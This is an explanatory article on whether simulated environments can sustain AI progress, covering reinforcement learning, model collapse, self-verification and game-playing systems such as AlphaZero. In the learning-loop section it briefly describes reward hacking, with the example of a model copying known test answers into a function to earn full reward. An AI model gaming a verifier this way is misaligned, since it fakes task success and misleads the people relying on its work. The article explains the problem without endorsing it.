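# Can simulated environments sustain AI progress, or do AI systems need contact with the real world?

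## What the question asks and how AI systems learn from environments

An artificial intelligence system can learn from records of what people have written and done, or by attempting tasks and adjusting to the results. Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage known as pretraining. The model then attempts tasks such as programming exercises or mathematics problems, something judges its answers, and the training process changes the model accordingly.

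An environment is anything an AI system can act in and get a response from, such as a game, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a mock office, or a real warehouse. A simulated environment runs on a computer and either stands in for a real task or is itself the task, as in chess. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, reset them after every failure, and let a system make mistakes that would cost money or injure someone in the real world. But someone has to build the simulation, and a system can't discover anything in it that the builder left out.

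If simulated practice is enough, AI progress depends mainly on computing power and the supply of good environments. Otherwise, progress is also limited by how quickly customers respond, machines operate and laboratory experiments finish. The answer therefore matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

### The learning loop

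Suppose a software function that counted the days between two dates gave the wrong number whenever 29 February fell between them. A user reported the bug and an engineer fixed it. An AI developer can turn the bug and its fix into a training exercise.

To set the problem, the developer restores the code to its state before the repair and places it, with the bug report, on an isolated virtual computer. The model then makes an attempt. It reads the report, opens files, edits the function, runs the program, gets an error message and edits again. When it stops, a separate program called the verifier runs tests that the model has not seen, such as twenty pairs of dates with known answers. A verifier can also be a model or a person who judges attempts. The verifier returns a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt went. Here the reward is 1 if all twenty answers are right and 0 otherwise.

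The last step is the update. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely. Training by trial and error of this sort is reinforcement learning. One common version has the model attempt the same problem many times and compares each result with the average:

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

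Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, R̄ is the average reward over all the attempts, and p is the probability that the model gave to the attempt it made. The symbol ∇ marks the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The algorithm therefore pushes the model strongly towards the few attempts that worked and weakly away from the rest. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

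In an account of its engineering work on reinforcement learning, the chipmaker NVIDIA describes the same cycle as acting, observing, scoring and updating. It contrasts this with pretraining, which uses a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own data, and that data changes as the system improves.

The reward in the example depends only on the twenty pairs of dates. It doesn't measure whether the repair slowed the program or whether another engineer could understand it. A model that found the twenty answers in a file could copy them into the function and earn the full reward. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or the environment without doing the intended task.

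A benchmark has most of the same parts as a training environment, but it doesn't update the model. Developers run a model through a fixed set of tasks and publish the share it solves. The same software can be used for both training and testing. This is one reason to read scores with care, since a high score means much less if the model has practised on the test.

Then the developer releases the model, and programmers use it on their own code. One accepts the model's repair, another rewrites half of it, and a third reports three weeks later that the payroll came out wrong. Deployment data are records of what happened in real work, including failures and user reactions. They can contain things that nobody thought of when writing the twenty tests. But they arrive late, and it is often hard to tell which of the model's actions caused a problem.

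### Three meanings of contact

People who argue about whether AI needs contact with the real world use the phrase for at least three things.

Contact with the real world can mean having once learned from human records. A language model that has never operated outside a data centre has still learned from bug reports, laboratory notes and letters of complaint by people who dealt with the world directly. This contact is second-hand and ends when the collecting stops, but there is a great deal of it. Even the date exercise depends on it, because a real user ran into the bug.

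Contact with the real world can also mean live feedback during training. For example, a robot drops a cup, a chemical reaction yields less than expected, or a user rejects a suggestion, and the developer uses the result to change the model's weights.

Contact with the real world can also mean real use, in which the system does work whose outcome matters to somebody. The system does not necessarily learn from this work. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton objects that the weights of a large language model never change while it talks to people. His colleague Khurram Javed acknowledges an exception in the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the model in one batch.

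Cursor's model thus has contact in all three senses. A chatbot with frozen weights was trained on human records and is used in the real world, but it gets no live feedback from the world until its developer trains the next version. AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone and reached superhuman strength without any of the three kinds of contact.

Many arguments confuse different senses of "contact with the real world". If a language model becomes good at office work after practising in mock offices, that is evidence that training can do without live feedback, but not that it can do without human records, because the model had already been trained on them. Similarly, a count of a product's users shows that people use it, but not whether anything from that use is fed back into training.

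### Silver and Sutton's three periods

Sutton had outlined a history of the problem a year earlier with David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) divides AI research into an era of simulation, an era of human data and an era of experience, which they believed was about to begin.

In the era of simulation, researchers applied reinforcement learning to tasks they could represent in a simulator with a clear reward. The resulting systems matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II. Silver and Sutton maintain that these agents "did not leap the gap" between simulation, meaning closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and reality, meaning open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. DeepMind (2021) had already described part of this limitation, noting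 that AlphaZero had to repeat its training from scratch for each new game, as did the systems that played StarCraft II and Dota 2.

Silver and Sutton's list of successes includes a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube and a system that managed cooling in Google's data centres. Both acted on physical things, but as in chess, an engineer could write down the goal as a number. The gap therefore has less to do with physical matter than with tasks like running an office, where part of the job is working out what would count as doing it well.

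AI systems gained the missing breadth in the era of human data. Text collections contain examples of almost every task that people write about, so a single language model could compose poems, solve physics problems and summarise contracts. But in Silver and Sutton's view, AI systems lost the ability to discover things, because a model that imitates people learns what people already know. Human raters don't remove this limit, because a rater usually scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, and the model cannot learn a strategy that the rater undervalues. This criticism applies to imitation and human judgement used alone. Language models had already begun to move past both by 2025, and Silver and Sutton cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning as an early sign of the change.

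In the era of experience, agents would learn mostly from data that they generate by acting over months or years, rather than in short conversations. Their rewards would be grounded, meaning that they come from the consequences of actions in the environment. People can provide grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good gives one, but an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good does not. For vague goals, Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that adapts to the user. If a person asks to get fitter, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then correct the combination using the person's later reports of satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

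Silver and Sutton use the history of science to argue that agents need grounding in the real world. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Further reflection within any of these systems would not have exposed its errors. People got beyond each of them by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that cannot test its ideas this way, however sophisticated, becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

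This is hard to dispute for the empirical sciences, but it has less force where a computer can settle what is true. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, learned by submitting proofs to a formal checker, and Silver and Sutton themselves count this as experience. They also accept measurements from a materials simulator as a grounded reward for an agent that looks for stronger materials. By that standard, a simulation is enough if its response, rather than a person's opinion, determines the reward. The echo-chamber argument sets a higher standard by requiring data that can overturn inherited assumptions. A materials simulator contains the physics that its programmers believed. An agent could use it to find an alloy that nobody had thought of, but could never learn from it that the simulator's equations fail for that alloy.

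### Ineffable Intelligence

The difference between the two standards matters in practice because of what Silver did next. He left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. As of September it had no product. The Next Web's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) describes the company's plan as an attempt to extend the idea behind AlphaZero from board games to the world. That idea is self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

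Ineffable Intelligence plans to train its agents in simulation. Constantin (2026) writes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that Silver's answer to the limits of language models is agents that learn by acting inside simulated worlds. Two of the company's investors describe the plan similarly. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe an agent that learns without pretraining or human data "in a world built to teach it", and Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) refers to "engineering environments". Investors have an incentive to make a plan sound finished, and the company has published no roadmap, so these statements are evidence of little more than intent.

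The plan matches the 2025 paper on where knowledge should come from. The agent generates its own data, the environment supplies the reward, and human raters' judgment doesn't limit what the agent can learn. The plan fits less well on grounding. Silver and Sutton wrote that agents would act in streams of real-world experience and would have to collect observations from the world to correct the knowledge they had inherited. They also wrote that the weakness of the earlier period was its failure to get from simulators to reality. Ineffable is going back to simulators, and without the human data that gave language models their breadth. AlphaProof, by contrast, began with around a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs. An agent trained without human data has fewer human errors to repeat, but it still learns whatever errors the builders put into its simulated world.

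World models, which learn to predict what will happen next and so can serve as simulators, might narrow the gap between simulation and the real world. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes them as central to the company's vision. In the 2025 paper, however, the agent keeps correcting its world model by interacting with the world. Without that interaction, a world model would only become a more accurate copy of the simulator it learned from.

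Sutton, Silver's co-author, has meanwhile taken the opposite position. He now runs a company called Oak Lab with Javed, and in the Sequoia interview he dismisses synthetic worlds as a substitute for the real one. He argues that the world is so complex that "any simulation of it is microscopic". The interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers must have repeatedly noticed where the simulator differed from real driving and fixed it, so the systems were still getting feedback from the world through them. He wants agents to build their own simulators from experience, so that they can also fix them.

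### The test that Cotra and Narayanan agree on

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) is a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk* between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who worked on preparing for very advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. Systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but he thinks much of that learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Developers must wait for the data to accumulate, and people may not want a system to practise on them.

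Cotra asked whether developers could instead do most of the training on games, code and other simulated domains, where data is easy to collect, and have the resulting skill carry over to tasks where data is scarce, such as booking travel. This would depend on transfer, the degree to which a skill learned on one kind of task works on another. Narayanan replied that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis".

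He also said the most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world capability purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra asked whether an agent that was reliable but too slow and expensive to sell would count. He said it would, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He doubted that agents would be reliable, and he linked this concern to the harm a mistake does. A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money, while a research assistant that writes a flawed report does limited harm.

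The words "or mostly" matter because neither Cotra nor Narayanan is asking whether a system can manage with no real data. In Cotra's illustration, ten million practice runs on video games might reduce the real-world examples a system needs to become a lawyer or a machine learning engineer from ten million to ten thousand. If transfer saved that much, the remaining real-world practice would cost a company little, and its system could learn most of a skill before the public noticed. If transfer saved only half of the real-world examples, Narayanan's speed limit would barely change.

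Where a developer draws the boundary of the laboratory also affects the result. Cotra groups internal deployment, in which an AI company uses its own models for its work, with games and simulations as a source of easily collected data. But the company's engineers are real users with deadlines, so a system that learned from them would have had live feedback and real use, even if no customer had used it.

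Cotra also pointed out that measuring transfer requires knowing what a model trained on, which AI companies do not publish. A model may book a flight correctly because training on other tasks made it more capable in general, or because its developer had already trained it on ten thousand flight bookings.

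## What a system can and cannot learn without new data from outside

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. It trained in a closed system, a process that receives no new information from outside once it has started. Through self-play, it developed openings, tactics and strategies that nobody had put in. Yet the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, seems to make this impossible.

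The inequality concerns mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that somebody has collected about it, and Y anything that a computer produces from X. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Processing data can't add information about W, though it can lose some. The same limit applies to synthetic data, the training examples that a model generates, because everything in them comes from the model and whatever went into it.

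### Facts and consequences

Given enough computing power, a system can work out the consequences of known rules without new data from outside, but it may need such data to learn facts about the world. The best move in a chess position is a consequence of the rules of chess. No observation could change it, and someone with unlimited computing power could work it out from the rulebook. AlphaZero needed thousands of processor-hours to work out good moves, but it needed no outside data. In contrast, calculation from known rules cannot settle whether a drug works if those rules leave the answer open.

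Suppose that a drug helps either 30% or 60% of patients, and a researcher thinks the two rates equally likely. She has no patients to test, so she simulates 20. The program picks one of the two rates at random, then has each simulated patient recover with that probability. Twelve recover. To measure how strongly this result favors the 60% rate, she divides its probability if the drug's true rate is 60% by its probability if the true rate is 30%. The drug's true rate had no effect on the simulation, so the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. The odds therefore remain even, however many patients she simulates.

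Then she treats 20 real patients, and 12 recover. Now the ratio is

(0.6¹² × 0.4⁸) / (0.3¹² × 0.7⁸) = 2¹² × (4/7)⁸ ≈ 4,096 × 0.0114 ≈ 47

Each recovery doubles the odds in favour of 60%, and each failure multiplies them by 4/7. The odds go from even to about 47 to 1, a probability of 98%. Her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits.

The computer was still useful. Before treating anyone, she could have used it to calculate that nine or more recoveries out of 20 would favour the higher rate and eight or fewer the lower one, and to choose how many patients to recruit. Both answers follow from what she already knew. The danger is losing track of which data came from the simulator. If she had programmed it with the 60% rate alone, 12 of 20 simulated patients would have recovered on average, and counting them as real would have made her 47 to 1 confident in her own assumption.

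### What there is to learn from a simple rule

Data can contain information that is still out of reach. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the example of a list of digits that are all 0 except for a single 1, which could be anywhere. In a list of 1,024 digits, the position of the 1 carries 10 bits of information. By the paper's formula, someone who has looked at one digit has on average about 0.01 bits of this information, someone who has looked at half the list has 5.5, and someone who has read it all has 10. The list stays the same, but more work gives access to more of the information in it.

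Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into a measure of how much there is to learn from a dataset with limited computing power. They consider every program that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It measures the structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. Such a learner can't distinguish the remaining bits from noise.

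Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, which are very simple simulated worlds. Each world is a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They ran various rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15 the pattern simply repeats, and the models soon predicted the last row perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, because the rule produces moving patterns that collide in partly predictable ways. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

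An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from running even rule 54 that wasn't already in the rule's short description, so the data processing inequality still holds. Real learners have limited computing power, so running a simulation can produce something worth learning. But the amount of data a simulator produces is a poor guide to its value, since rule 30 could generate vast amounts of data that no practical learner could tell from coin flips.

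Finzi and colleagues also trained models on the same chess games written in two ways. Putting the final position before the moves made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. After further training, the models trained on this version did no better on chess puzzles than the others but were considerably better at estimating which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures structure of every kind, which may not help with a particular task. For example, a model could learn a great deal of structure from rule 54 without learning anything about drugs.

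### Schaul's three conditions

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if it gets informative feedback that matches what people want from it, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing power and memory.

Feedback is difficult in a closed system because the people who care about the result are outside it. They can watch the agent, but if they send in their verdicts, the system is no longer closed. The agent has to learn from a substitute for their judgment, such as a reward function, that somebody built before training started. For example, a company that wants software its customers will like can write tests in advance, but the system can't use customers' complaints during training. Reinforcement learning corrects the agent's behaviour based on its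 reward but can't correct the reward itself. If the substitute has a flaw, longer training leaves more room for reward hacking.

Coverage is a separate problem. The agent's own actions determine what data it sees, so it can miss a good strategy by never trying it, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. A system that learns from its own output also tends to produce a narrower range of outputs over time, so its designers have to build in some pressure to explore.

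Schaul treats scale as a temporary obstacle. Computing power keeps growing, and with enough of it, fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithms have repeatedly solved problems once thought out of reach. He regards feedback and coverage as the lasting limits because extra hardware doesn't provide information about what people want or ensure that a system explores the right possibilities.

For language, Schaul found no existing form of feedback good enough in 2024. Scoring a model on next-word prediction can't take it beyond its training data, and the score corresponds only loosely to usefulness. Human ratings express what people want, but collecting new ones brings in outside data, so the system is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate stored ratings keeps the system closed, but an agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Mathematics avoids most of these problems because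 a proof checker supplies reliable feedback. Schaul imagines a closed system that uses such feedback to build up lemmas until it proves the Riemann hypothesis.

For other subjects, he proposes having agents play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule, so that no single score has to capture everything people value. A critic would decide which games were worth playing, and could judge a game after the agent had played it for a while, which is easier than designing a flawless game in advance. This reduces the feedback problem but does not remove it, because in a closed system the critic is another substitute built beforehand.

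Schaul's claim about "any desired capability" is consistent with the drug example, because the feedback condition requires the relevant facts to be in the system before it closes. Suppose the desired capability is predicting which patients will recover. The feedback matches reality only if simulated patients recover at the true rate, and whoever built the simulator could ensure that only by knowing the rate or having data that revealed it.

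### Training on a model's own output

The simplest closed loop for a language model has no verifier at all. The model writes text, its successor learns to imitate the text, and the process repeats. Zenil and colleagues show why this has no tendency to improve anything. If Q is the probability distribution of the old model's output and R that of the new model, the new model's expected loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

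H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, which the new model can't change. D(Q‖R) measures the difference between the two models and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible new model is therefore an exact copy of the old one.

Real students are not exact copies, and their errors add up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things disappear first. If one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, a sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A successor trained only on that sample would have no information about the disease, and later generations could not recover it. In this simplified setting, with samples of a fixed size, the process continues until only one kind of output is left.

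Shumailov and colleagues ran their main experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Training on Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a dataset of the same size to replace the articles, trained the next generation on it, and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting the original articles. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. But when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, predictions worsened only slightly.

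Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers usually keep their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to everything collected so far. The larger dataset explained only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

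In a simple linear model, the arithmetic shows why. Take the error of the first model as 1. The error after n generations is then roughly

replacing the data: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n

replacing them with ever larger synthetic sets: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … ≈ log n

keeping everything: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65

Only the last sum stays below a fixed limit. The protection was also incomplete outside the linear model. In a parallel experiment on pictures of faces, errors rose slowly even when all the data were kept, and details such as glasses disappeared. In the story experiment, a fixed set of good "original" stories prevented the decline, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

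Later work supports this emphasis on stability. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output, and finds that a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if its sources are stable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) mentions a proof that keeping old data as new data is added prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

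*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a theorem by which a share of synthetic data as small as 0.1% can stop a model from generalising better. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding, because a model's error can stop falling while staying below a ceiling. The dispute is partly about terminology. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of them conflicting, and argues that the popular version of the threat is oversimplified.

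Zenil and colleagues work out how much outside data would be enough in a case where each generation mixes some correct data with its predecessor's output. If the correct share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the original error eventually vanishes. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains permanently. The outcome in this model depends on the total correction over time. An AI system trained almost entirely on synthetic data could therefore remain accurate, provided that it keeps receiving correct data and the share doesn't shrink too fast.

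Synthetic data can improve a model as well as avoid harming it. In his Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had a model generate extra training text from a fixed amount of human data, and the extra text improved the model's own pretraining without help from a stronger chatbot. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the new text contained no new facts about the world. It made more of the existing text's content usable, much as reading further along the list of digits did.

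### When checking is easier than answering

Selection can also produce a set of outputs that is better than the model's average output. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic examples worked much better than unchecked ones, and sometimes better than the full set written by people. If the model does its own checking, no new information enters from outside, and any improvement depends on the model being better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

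In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this difference as the generation-verification gap. They had a model answer each question 128 times and grade its own answers. The gap is the accuracy of the answers the model approved minus the accuracy of all its answers. A positive gap means the model could improve by training on the answers it approved.

Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, so a model can gain a lot by checking its own answers. On four-by-four puzzles, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, or weights, was right 9% of the time, but about 26% of the answers it approved were right. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a grid reliably either. On trivia questions, even the largest version, which answered about 41% correctly, gained less than one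 percentage point.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that factual questions are more promising than the trivia result suggests. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer unaided, but this gap usually closed with more training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts with different amounts of coverage, such as old basketball scores. Self-checking could therefore bring out facts that a model has half learned, but not facts missing from its training text.

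The models also could not reliably catch a fact that had gone out of date. After Davidson and colleagues trained them on a changed answer, they began to give the new answer, but they still accepted the old one as well when asked to check it.

The gains from repeated self-checking also run out. In experiments by Song and colleagues on school mathematics, the gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They had probably lost some correct but unusual answers because they failed to recognise them, which is another case of the coverage problem. These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the share of errors that self-checking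 removed rose with pretraining compute, so stronger models may gain more. But a closed loop of this kind can improve a model only until the gap is used up.

A checker that doesn't depend on a model's judgement can expose the model's errors. Zenil and colleagues argue that pure self-imitation can't produce an intelligence explosion, but they accept that a chess program isn't closed in their sense, because the rules determine who won regardless of what the program predicts. The same goes for a program that makes code faster and measures the result on a trusted test, and for a prover that submits its work to a proof checker. An AI scientist that ran its own experiments could work without people and still be open to correction.

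The concession covers most of what developers now do. Zenil and colleagues argue that the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they define this broadly enough to include any system that builds and tests explicit programs, equations or rules, and they name Fable and Astra as examples of leading developers' systems that already take this approach. Their argument therefore counts against a system that grades itself by its own opinions, but much less against one that trains on tests it can't influence. They still worry about the tests themselves. A chess program can use the same rules forever, but a system that expands into new subjects needs new ways of judging its work, and if it writes those too, there must be some other way to find out when they are wrong.

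### How far existing data could go

A closed system can begin with a great deal of information about the world. Language models start with a large share of everything people have written, and it is unclear how much a better reasoner could learn from it. Two essays from 2008 give opposite answers.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve hard problems quickly. He argued that nobody, however intelligent, could cure ageing just by thinking about it, because finding out how cells age takes experiments, and cellular processes take time. Simulations wouldn't remove this delay, because a simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check against the real thing whether the omission mattered.

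The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* to show how little data a powerful enough mind might need. In his story, a civilisation of extremely intelligent people receives a very slow message from another universe and works out a great deal about the senders' physics from the first few pictures. He suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

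Knowing that a hypothesis is true takes more evidence than coming up with it. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by far less than a webcam can record, so those three frames couldn't show which theory is right. Similarly, even the most intelligent reader of the drug trial can't justify odds better than 47 to 1 between the two hypotheses from its 20 patients.

Kelly's argument is weaker when people have already collected the decisive data but haven't yet understood them. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used recorded irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position on the first night they looked. He later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist, and general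 relativity eventually explained the oddity. Le Verrier's reasoning was similar in both cases, and astronomers could tell which conclusion was right only by looking for the planets.

The journalist Timothy Lee applies a version of Kelly's point to simulators in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an undated essay from before Waymo's driverless taxis carried passengers on freeways. His example is an AI system that designs rockets by launching them in simulation. No computer can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmers must decide what to leave out, and doing that well requires knowing how rockets fail. For instance, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who knew this could include it in the simulator, but they could also just build a better tank. If they didn't know, they probably wouldn't account for sloshing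 in either the simulator or the tank.

Lee's objection is stronger for some omissions than for others. Sloshing follows from the known physics of fluids, so a simulator that modelled the fuel in enough detail would show it even if no engineer had thought of it. As computing gets cheaper, programmers can include more detail, and simulators can predict more of a rocket's failures. More computing power helps less with Lee's other example, a Chinese government that wants to simulate an invasion of Taiwan. The result would depend on where troops are, which weapons the other side has kept secret and how the American public would react. A computer can't deduce these from first principles, and no government can stage practice invasions to find them out.

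A modest amount of real data can support a lot of simulation. By 2021 Waymo's software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee attributes the quality of the simulator to the real miles, which gave Waymo something to check it against. Simulated rocket landings also need checking against reality, because the program still has to land a real rocket. Chess needs no such check, because a game won on a simulated board is a real game of chess.

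## Games and mathematics, where the rules can be simulated exactly

The case for simulation is strongest in chess and in checking mathematical proofs, where the simulator contains no mistakes. These fields show what training can achieve without a sim-to-real gap, the engineers' term for the performance a system loses when it moves from simulation to the real world. A robot that learned to walk on a simulated floor, for example, may slip on a real one.

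### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For any position s, the network produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a forecast of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random weights, so neither output is useful at first.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the program then improves by playing against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The search favours moves that have a high probability in p, that have led to good forecasts, and that it has not tried often. The share of simulations that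 went to each move forms a new list of probabilities, π, from which the program draws its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.

The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast was far from the result. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search ranked highly. The third, where c is a constant, keeps the weights from growing too large.

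Suppose the network gives a bishop sacrifice a probability of 5% and a quiet retreat 60%. The search tries the sacrifice a few times, finds that it wins the queen several moves later, and ends up spending 500 of its 800 simulations (62.5%) on it. Training then moves the network's probability for the sacrifice from 5% towards 62.5%. When a similar position comes up again, the search begins with the sacrifice and can use its simulations to look further ahead. The results then train the network again.

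Song and colleagues' self-checking language models stopped improving within two or three rounds. AlphaZero could keep improving for much longer because its lookahead search repeatedly found better moves than the network's first choice. The rules also determined the winner, so a network that overrated a bad position lost games and learned from the losses.

After training AlphaZero on each of three games, Silver and colleagues had it play a 100-game match against a strong program.

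| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero's short training times depended on a great deal of hardware. About 5,000 specialised chips generated games while another 64 trained the network. In chess, the system played about 1,360 games a second, and a person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to match the total it played in training. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, and during training it independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often.

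Critics complained that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish by giving it little memory and a fixed minute for each move. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to tournament chess, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so most of its strength came from what its network had learned about which moves were worth examining.

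### StarCraft II and Dota 2

A video game is also its own simulator, since an agent can train on the same software that people play. But AlphaZero's method doesn't transfer easily to StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds a base and an army. Players can't see most of what their opponent is doing, so a search can't work out the next position from the rules. Players also act many times a minute, and an untrained agent that clicks at random will almost never build an army. It would lose nearly every game against a competent opponent and learn little about what to do differently. This is the coverage problem that Schaul describes, and it arises even in a perfect simulator.

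DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human players from about 971,000 recorded games. It then trained for 44 days in a league that included older versions of itself and agents trained only to find its weaknesses. The league included older versions because an agent that plays only its latest self can forget how to beat strategies it no longer faces. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, while the agents that DeepMind trained without human games were much weaker.

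OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-against-five team game Dota 2, learned without human games but needed far more practice. It trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI's engineers also rewarded useful steps such as collecting gold, so that the program had something to learn from before it could win. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in a version of the game limited to 17 of its more than 100 characters.

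AlphaStar learned from recorded human games, and OpenAI Five learned from a reward that people designed using their knowledge of the game. An exact simulator made both programs possible, but unlike AlphaZero, neither learned from the rules and the final result alone.

### How Lean makes mathematics resemble a game

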